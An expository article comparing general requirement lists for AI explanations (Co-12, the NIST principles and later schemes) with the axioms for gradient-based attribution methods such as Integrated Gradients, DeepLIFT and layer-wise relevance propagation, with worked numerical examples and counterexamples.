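# Requirements for Gradient-Based Attribution Methods and for Interpretable Models, Compared with General Requirements for Explanations

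## What is being explained, and what is asked of every explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make trained models, or their individual outputs, understandable to people. These people include developers looking for errors, doctors who want to know what a suggested diagnosis is based on, and loan applicants rejected by a bank. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms".

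Researchers have drawn up many general lists of requirements for such explanations, such as being faithful to the model, short and useful to the reader. Two families of technique also have their own requirements. Gradient-based attribution methods use the derivatives of a trained model, usually a neural network, to score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Researchers evaluate them against mathematical axioms and experimental tests. Interpretable models need no separate explainer because their structure serves as the explanation, so their requirements concern that structure, such as how many rules a model may contain. Some of these special requirements state a general requirement more precisely, while others conflict with the general one or share only its name.

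### Models, gradients and attributions

For the purposes of explanation, a trained model is a function $F$ that takes a list of input features, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, and returns a number called the score. The features might be income and missed payments in a loan model, or pixel brightness values in an image classifier. A classifier computes one score for each class, and an explanation usually concerns the class with the highest score. Training has already fixed the function's internal parameters, so only the input can vary.

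The gradient of $F$ at an input is the list of its partial derivatives, $\partial F/\partial x_1, \ldots, \partial F/\partial x_n$. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when a single feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes all $n$ derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

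Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list of numbers into a picture. They started from the easy case, a linear model $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

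The gradient therefore plays the same role as the weights in the linear model. To draw their map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of each pixel's three values (one each for red, green and blue), and arranged the results in the shape of the image. Researchers call this a saliency map or heat map. A bright spot means only that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, not whether the score would rise or fall, because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

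An attribution is a more ambitious object. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the score, relative to a baseline input $x'$. The baseline stands for the absence of whatever the features record. People assign blame in much the same way, they argue, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. A pixel has no value that simply means "absent", so the analyst picks a whole reference input at which the score is close to neutral. For an object classifier this is typically a black image, and for a text model a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. (Many people also read the plain gradient as an attribution, with no baseline at all.)

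A small example shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose a lender's model computes $F = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, where $x_1$ is income in tens of thousands and $x_2$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$ scores 6. The gradient is $(2, -3)$ for every applicant, and multiplying each derivative by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the attributions. Against a baseline of no income and no missed payments, income contributes $+8$ and the missed payment $-3$. Against a typical applicant with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, income contributes $+2$ and the missed payment contributes nothing, because the typical applicant has also missed one. Both sets of attributions are correct answers to different questions. For a linear model, the analyst has to choose only the baseline, but a deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the analyst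 must also choose where to evaluate it.

### Post hoc explanations and interpretable models

A gradient map is a post hoc explanation, produced by a separate procedure after the model is trained. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) expresses the contrast with interpretable models in symbols, using $f$ for the model and $e$ for the explanation method. A post hoc method produces $e(f(x))$, which is separate from $f(x)$ and may not match it. In an interpretable model $e = f$, meaning that the model that makes the prediction also explains it.

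The term "interpretable model" covers several different designs. A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by fixed weights, adds the results and ignores the other features. A small decision tree sends each input through a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and sums the values read off the curves, so a person can plot and inspect each feature's effect separately. A part-prototype model compares patches of an image with typical parts learned in training, such as the markings on a bird's wing, and classifies the image by the parts it finds. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, and computes its final output from those alone.

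Part-prototype models and concept bottleneck models usually contain a neural network, and a reader can follow only the steps after it. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge this for part-prototype models, which show how parts lead to classes and deliberately hide the underlying matrix multiplications. So $e = f$ is an idealisation for these models, and researchers disagree about how much of $f$ a person must be able to read.

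Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that post hoc methods let people interpret an opaque model without reducing its predictive performance, though the interpretation often leaves the model's mechanism unclear. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible. They add that for many current systems, including large language models, nobody knows of a version that is interpretable by design, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

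### Why anyone asks

Lipton attributes the demand for interpretability to the fact that training usually optimises predictive accuracy, while the people who deploy a model often need something that accuracy does not capture. He finds five such needs in the literature.

The first is trust, which Lipton considers badly defined. If it means confidence that a model performs well, then accuracy figures ought to be enough and interpretability adds nothing. In a more demanding sense, trust means willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. The second is causality. Scientists hope that a model's learned associations will suggest hypotheses about causes, although training doesn't guarantee this. The third is transferability, the need for a model to hold up when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues,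 that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Presumably those patients had survived because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage might have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

The fourth need is informativeness, which matters when a person makes the decision and wants more from the model than its output, such as similar past cases. The last need is fair and ethical decision making, since the usual accuracy figures give little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

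These needs do not all require the same kind of explanation. The hospital has to learn how its model treats asthma, and an explanation that misdescribes the model could lead to deaths. Similar cases may help a doctor even if, as Lipton allows, they do not show how the model works internally. A general list of requirements has to work for both the hospital and the doctor.

### Twelve general properties

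Nauta and colleagues drew up one of the most extensive lists of properties that explanations should have. They collected the properties from conceptual writing on what makes an explanation good, merged different terms for the same idea, and tried to keep overlap small. They named the resulting twelve the Co-12 properties and grouped them by whether each mostly concerns an explanation's content, its presentation or its user.

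| Group | Property | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Agreement with what the model actually does; most other authors call this faithfulness |
| Content | Output-completeness and reasoning-completeness | Coverage of the model's output and of its internal working |
| Content | Consistency | Identical explanations for identical inputs |
| Content | Continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs; also known as stability |
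| Content | Contrastivity | An answer to "why this and not that?" or "what if?" |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Features, and relations between them, that a person can understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | Small size, without repetition |
| Presentation | Composition | A clear format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Information on how certain the prediction, or the explanation itself, is |
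| User | Context | Relevance to the user's needs and level of expertise |
| User | Coherence | Agreement with the user's prior knowledge and beliefs |
| User | Controllability | A way for the user to correct the explanation or interact with it |

People most easily confuse correctness with coherence. An explanation is coherent if it looks reasonable, but it may still misdescribe the model. A correct explanation of a badly trained model, on the other hand, will look absurd. Nauta and colleagues stress that a person cannot tell just by inspecting a strange heat map whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

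In an early example, Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. The correct location was missing from their five guesses for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. That was a respectable result for a network trained without object locations, and it shows that the maps tend to fall on the object, but not how much the network relied on the object. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly described by Sundararajan and colleagues, their method also highlighted the leaf. A score for locating the butterfly would count the leaf as a mistake, even though the network may well have used it as evidence.

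Consistency includes several demands. Determinism requires that running the method twice on the same input gives the same result. Implementation invariance requires that two models that compute the same function receive the same explanation, even if they are built differently. Nauta and colleagues also cite a proposal by Atanasova and colleagues that models trained from different random seeds should receive the same explanation when they follow the same reasoning. A plain gradient automatically meets the first two demands because it depends only on the function. It does not automatically meet the third, because two separately trained networks can have different gradients.

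Nauta and colleagues use "completeness" for two kinds of coverage, output-completeness and reasoning-completeness, whereas researchers on gradients reserve the word for an axiom about what attributions add up to. An explanation can also have one kind of coverage without the other. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network has full reasoning-completeness, but nobody could read it. A simple stand-in model that copies the network's predictions may cover the outputs well but reveal nothing about how the network reaches them.

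That print-out also shows that the twelve properties can conflict. Nauta and colleagues say that coverage must be balanced against compactness, and they report that opinion is divided on one part of the confidence property because people are poor at judging probabilities. The list does not weight or rank the properties to settle such conflicts.

### What researchers checked in practice

Nauta and colleagues then used their list to review how researchers evaluate explanations. They searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and off-topic work, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method.

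Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the application field. Most papers that measured anything covered one or two of the twelve properties, and coherence was one of the two most common choices. Some papers skipped measurement because they considered their model interpretable by design. In response, Nauta and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that such models should face the same standards as post hoc methods.

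The titles *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* contain none of the three word stems, so a title search can miss central work on gradients. The percentages describe papers presented as work on explanation or interpretation, and they may be somewhat off for gradient methods.

Moshkovitz and colleagues carried out a similar count on 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. They checked the model's answers by hand on only 25 question-and-paper pairs and agreed with 88% of them, so the figures are rough. The figures also don't prove that user studies have become rarer since the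 earlier review, which covered more conferences and counted differently. The low share of formal definitions matters more, because a paper can claim to test faithfulness without stating what would count as faithful.

### Other general lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much shorter list in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), after a workshop and public comment. The first principle, Explanation, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, but sets no standard for their quality. The second, Meaningful, requires that the intended audience understand the explanation. The third, Explanation Accuracy, requires the explanation to reflect correctly why the system produced its output. The fourth, Knowledge Limits, concerns the system more than the explanation.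 It requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a bird species classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird.

Phillips and colleagues expect accuracy and meaningfulness to conflict, so they decline to specify a measure of accuracy. In their example, "Tornado warning: take action" omits why the forecasters issued the warning, so it would be inaccurate by some measures, but its brevity lets a wide audience act on it in time.

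More recent lists redraw the boundaries. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, compared Co-12 with a number of rival schemes and arrived at seven requirements:

- parsimony: the explanation is concise;
- plausibility: it fits human expectations;
- coverage: the method can explain every case;
- fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning;
- continuity: similar cases receive similar explanations;
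- consistency: repeated runs agree;
- efficiency: the method is fast and widely applicable.

They left out controllability, composition, context and confidence, either because automatic measures cannot capture these properties or because the properties concern how an explanation is presented. They merged correctness with coverage of the model's reasoning because, they argued, the two cannot be separated in practice. They also added efficiency, although Nauta and colleagues had excluded running time as irrelevant to quality.

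Dembinsky and colleagues depart furthest from Co-12 on consistency. They keep determinism but reject the idea that different models trained on the same data should receive the same explanation, because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) instead merges consistency and continuity into robustness. It draws on the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, and reduces an extended version of Co-12 to six requirements: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. A method advertised as "consistent" may therefore have passed different tests, depending on which list its developers had in mind.

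Work from 2026 has so far adapted the older lists more than replaced them. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) adapts Co-12 to graph neural networks, whose inputs consist of nodes and links, and measures ten properties. The closest to a new general list is a five-point checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues, but it applies to research papers rather than explanations. According to the checklist, a paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, name a concrete application, and evaluate the method with its intended users.

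*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) makes the requirements part of the definition. It defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of the target group understand something, in a given context and for a given purpose. An unfaithful heat map is therefore not an explanation under this definition, though under the NIST principles it is an inaccurate explanation.

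### From a property to a test

Every list above includes faithfulness in some form, but none gives a single formula for it. Nauta and colleagues found six kinds of automatic test for correctness and one for consistency. The correctness tests range from deleting features and watching the score to training a model on artificial data whose rule the researcher knows. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, 18 of which directly concern fidelity, and observed that few measures in the collection come with a threshold for what counts as good. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

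Several tests for one property would do little harm if they agreed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that they need not. They take three established formulas. Two of these score a rationale $R$, meaning a set of features that an explanation singles out as important. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score on the full input, $s(x^{R})$ for its score when only the features in $R$ remain, and $s(x^{\setminus R})$ for its score when those features are gone:

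$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency, since the chosen features should support the prediction by themselves, and high comprehensiveness, since removing them should weaken the prediction. The third formula, infidelity, applies to attributions. It is the mean squared error when the attributions are used to predict how much the score changes under random perturbations of the input.

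Suppose a classifier gives the review "Great, not bad" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation picks out "great", which scores 0.90 alone and leaves "not bad" at 0.80. Another picks out "not", which scores 0.40 alone and leaves "great, bad" at 0.50. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the chosen word is kept, and a smaller drop is better. It is 0.05 for "great" and 0.55 for "not", so "great" is the more faithful explanation by this measure. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen word is removed, and a larger drop is better. It is 0.15 for "great" and 0.45 for "not", so "not" is more faithful by this measure. The two measures give opposite rankings for the same model, even though both are calculated correctly.

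Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three formulas can reverse each other's ranking in this way. They conclude that faithfulness is one common idea with unspecified parts, and that anyone who applies it has to justify how they fill in those parts for their use. Readers of a general list of requirements have to do this themselves. For gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues had already tried to fill in the parts in advance by writing their requirements as mathematical conditions that a method either satisfies or violates.

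## What axioms must gradient-based attribution methods obey?

Nobody knows the correct attributions, so a strange heat map may reflect an error in the method or in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to distinguish the two but did not find one.

One common experiment scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls. A steep fall could mean that the method picked the right pixels, but the score may also fall just because the scrambled image is unlike the training data. Another experiment measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, so it would count attribution to the butterfly's leaf as a mistake. In every experiment they considered, Sundararajan and colleagues could not separate the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. They therefore wrote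 down properties that attributions ought to have for any model, called them axioms, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

A proof that a method satisfies an axiom excludes only the errors that would violate that axiom, so their conclusion that this approach rules out errors of the method is too strong. Still, such a proof covers every model in a stated class, which no experiment can do, and one counterexample is enough to refute a false claim.

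### Sensitivity

An attribution method takes a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, and returns a number $A_i(F, x, x')$ for each feature $i$. Sensitivity (a) covers the simplest case, in which the input and the baseline differ in one feature only. If the outputs differ too, that feature must receive some credit or blame:

$$x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \neq i \ \text{ and } \ F(x) \neq F(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(F, x, x') \neq 0.$$

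The plain gradient violates this axiom, and a very small network is enough to show it. Neural networks consist of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider

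$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could have caused the change. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since $2 \times 0 = 0$. Researchers call this saturation. The same problem would occur in a lender's model whose score stops rising with income above some threshold. For a rich applicant, a gradient map would show income as having played no part in the decision.

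Sensitivity (a) is a weak axiom because any non-zero attribution satisfies it. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the smooth function $1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. An attribution of 0.034 satisfies the axiom while accounting for about 3% of the change.

The axiom also does not apply when two features change together. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network equivalent to $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are 0. Setting either input back to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time would also assign no importance to either, even though together they account for the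 whole output.

Sensitivity (b) concerns the opposite error, which is giving credit where none is due. If $F$ does not depend on feature $i$ at all, then

$$A_i(F, x, x') = 0.$$

Economists call this property "dummy", after a participant who contributes nothing. The plain gradient satisfies it, because the derivative with respect to an unused feature is zero everywhere.

### Implementation invariance

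Implementation invariance, one of the demands grouped under consistency, takes this form for attributions:

$$F(z) = G(z) \text{ for all } z \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(F, x, x') = A_i(G, x, x') \text{ for all } i.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons why attributions should not depend on how a network implements its function. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition does not mention how the network does its calculations. Second, a network often has more parameters than it needs, so several parameter settings may represent the same function, and the random starting point of training may decide which one results. They consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on this chance outcome.

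The plain gradient passes because, by the chain rule, a derivative comes out the same whichever intermediate steps a program uses to compute it.

### Completeness, linearity and symmetry

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(F, x, x') = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness implies sensitivity (a), because if only one feature differs, the whole change in output must be attributed to that feature. It also covers cases that sensitivity (a) misses. For example, in the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the two attributions must add up to 1, and the attribution for $1 - e^{-5x}$ must be 0.993.

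It also rules out attributions that exaggerate a feature's effect. Another example from Shrikumar and colleagues is a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.01$, just past the threshold, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input assigns the feature 10.01, about a thousand times the output. Just below the threshold, the attribution is 0.

The axiom matters most when people use the score's numeric value. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a customer might want to know how much each item adds to the premium. They also applied a complete method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. These percentages would mean little if the attributions did not add up to the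 score.

Linearity concerns models made by combining other models. For any two functions $F$ and $G$ and any constants $a$ and $b$,

$$A_i(aF + bG, x, x') = a\,A_i(F, x, x') + b\,A_i(G, x, x').$$

If a lender averages the scores of two models, for example, the attributions for the average must be the average of the attributions.

Symmetry preservation applies to features with interchangeable roles. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. If $F$ is symmetric in features $i$ and $j$, then

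$$x_i = x_j \ \text{ and } \ x'_i = x'_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(F, x, x') = A_j(F, x, x').$$

### Integrated Gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues built to satisfy all six axioms is called Integrated Gradients. It replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies that average by the distance each feature has moved:

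$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

With a black baseline, the line is a series of images that brighten steadily from black to the photograph. The score has to rise somewhere along this line, and the average includes the gradients there even if the function is flat at the photograph.

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2 and passes through $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the line, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 for the second half. Its average along the line is ½, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the rise in the output.

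The match is no coincidence. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which equates the total of a function's gradient along a path with the difference between its values at the two ends. To see this, write $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the point reached at stage $\alpha$, and $g(\alpha) = F(\gamma(\alpha))$ for the output there. Feature $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the chain rule gives

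$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of the attributions. The left-hand side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the change in output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist. The proof still works if the line crosses them at isolated points, because $g$ is continuous and has a derivative everywhere in between. A line can also run along a kink, as the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ does for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The partial derivatives then do not exist anywhere on the line, and the result depends on what the software returns in their place.

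The other axioms are easier to prove. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness, and sensitivity (b) follows because an unused feature has a zero derivative at every point of the line. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only derivatives of $F$, and linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear. For symmetry, if two symmetric features are equal at both ends of the straight line, they are equal all along it, so their derivatives agree at every point and their attributions are equal.

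That last step needs the straight line, but completeness holds for any path from baseline to input. Every path gives the same total and only divides it differently among the features. For $F = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, the straight line gives each feature ½. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ gives $x_1$ nothing, because raising it has no effect while $x_2$ is 0, and gives $x_2$ the full 1. Both attributions are complete, but only the first treats the two features alike.

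In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. With a zero baseline and a single point at the input itself, the method reduces to gradient times input. For the saturation example, 5 points give an attribution of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. Because of completeness, a user can check the error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in score.

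### Where the formula comes from

Economists had the same formula decades earlier for dividing the cost of a shared project. There, $F$ is the total cost, $x_i$ is the amount participant $i$ demands, and the attribution is that participant's bill. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the underlying theory in 1974, and Integrated Gradients corresponds to their method with a baseline of zero demand.

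Suppose two towns need 3 and 1 units of water, and supplying them costs the square of the total, which is 16. At full demand, the marginal cost is 8 per unit. Charging both towns that rate, as gradient times input does, brings in $24 + 8 = 32$, twice the actual cost, because the earlier units were cheaper to supply than the last one. The Aumann–Shapley method charges the average marginal cost as both demands grow in proportion from zero. That average is 4, so the towns pay 12 and 4, which covers the cost exactly.

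In cost sharing, completeness means that the bills add up to the total cost, and sensitivity (b) means that nobody pays for a project whose cost they do not affect. Implementation invariance is the only axiom that economists did not need to state, because they work directly with the cost function rather than with a network that implements it. The analogy also has limits, since a pixel's baseline lacks the obvious meaning that zero demand has.

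### Conservation and summation-to-delta

Two older methods send the score backwards through the network and share it out at every unit, and they have axioms of their own. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity they send back relevance. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its total. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, it receives

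$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ computed. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them. The governing axiom is layer-wise conservation, which requires the total relevance to be the same in every layer $l$:

$$F(x) = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone guarantees very little. They construct a rule that satisfies conservation but gives every feature the same sign as the score, so no feature counts as evidence against the prediction.

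Conservation also differs slightly from completeness, although Sarpong and Commey derive one from the other. Conservation requires relevance to add up to $F(x)$, while completeness requires attributions to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the two agree only if the baseline output $F(x')$ is zero.

A further problem is that biases can break conservation. A unit's total $z_j$ includes its bias $b_j$, which is not an input and cannot receive relevance. Bach and colleagues show that the unit therefore passes on $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, which may be less or more than $R_j$. Accordingly, two later works, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), state conservation for networks without biases. The second adds that it also holds if the rule leaves biases out of the denominator. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local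 Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses such a rule.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, has a baseline built in. It runs the network on the baseline as well as on the input and records how much every unit's activation changes. Its axiom is called summation-to-delta. If $\Delta t$ is the change in some unit $t$, and $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the part of that change due to the change in $x_i$, then

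$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

When $t$ is the network's output and the $x_i$ are its input features, this property is the same as completeness. DeepLIFT also requires it to hold at intermediate units. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, states the property.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule achieves the balance by replacing the derivative at each ReLU with an average slope, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example, $1 - x$ goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The average slope is ½, and $x$ receives the correct attribution of 1 in a single backward pass.

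In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found that DeepLIFT's attributions are not guaranteed to sum to the change in output in networks that multiply activations together, as some networks for text do. For example, when the input to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ changes from a baseline of zero to $(3, 1)$, the output rises from 0 to 2, but their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each feature 2, for a total of 4.

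### One function, two networks

DeepLIFT and relevance propagation both refer to the units inside the network, so they may treat two versions of one function differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that they do with this pair:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$
$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

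The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1, which $f$ does at the last unit and $g$ does at the first unit that handles $x_1$. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the last unit's total is the same in both networks. If $x_1$ is below 1, that total is zero or negative in both, so both outputs are 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input.

Both return 1 at $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. The pairs below give the attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

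| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, biases left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, biases in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |

The top three rows match the figures Sundararajan and colleagues report and are easy to check by hand. For Integrated Gradients, the output at each point $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The gradient is $(0, 0)$ for the first half of the line and $(1, -1)$ for the second, so the attributions are $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $1 \times (-\tfrac{1}{2})$ in both networks.

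In $f$, the last unit's total goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses an average slope of ½. The slopes at the earlier units are 1, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the last unit's total goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The output of the unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ goes from 0 to 2 while its total changes by 3, so its slope is ⅔, and $x_1$ receives $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. Unlike derivatives, average slopes do not generally obey the chain rule, so the result depends on each unit's starting and ending values.

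The published figures for relevance propagation hold only for the rule that leaves biases out of the denominator. In $f$, the last unit receives 3 and −1, so the denominator is 2 and the unit's relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, it receives 2 and −1, so the denominator is 1 and the relevance splits into 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, but they differ between the networks, which violates implementation invariance. The original rule of Bach and colleagues includes the bias in the denominator and returns 3 and −1 for both networks. Ancona and colleagues explain that this rule is the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs. It therefore inherits the gradient's implementation invariance, but it violates completeness because its attributions add up to 2 when the output is 1.

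Two further methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, violate sensitivity (a) on the same network $f$. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But both methods discard negative signals when backpropagating through a ReLU, and the signal to $x_2$ is negative, so they give $x_2$ an attribution of 0.

### Which methods satisfy which axioms?

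Sarpong and Commey collected such results in a matrix of methods and axioms, which includes two popular methods not yet described here. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Grad-CAM works with feature maps, the grids of numbers that a layer of an image network computes. It weights each map in the last such layer by the map's average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero.

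Some entries in the matrix contradict the definitions. DeepLIFT is marked as satisfying sensitivity (b) and symmetry, but $f$ and $g$ provide counterexamples to both. Consider a network that computes $f(x_1, x_2) - g(x_1, x_2) + x_3$. The first two terms always cancel, so the output is $x_3$, yet at $(3, 1, 1)$ DeepLIFT attributes −0.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. For symmetry, take $f(x_1, x_3) + g(x_2, x_3)$, in which swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ never changes the output. At $(3, 3, 1)$ the two features receive 1.5 and 2. DeepLIFT meets these axioms only if it is clear from the wiring that a feature is unused or that two features are interchangeable. The matrix also lists DeepLIFT's implementation invariance as dependent on the Rescale rule and the architecture, but $f$ and $g$ violate it under the Rescale rule using only sums and ReLUs.

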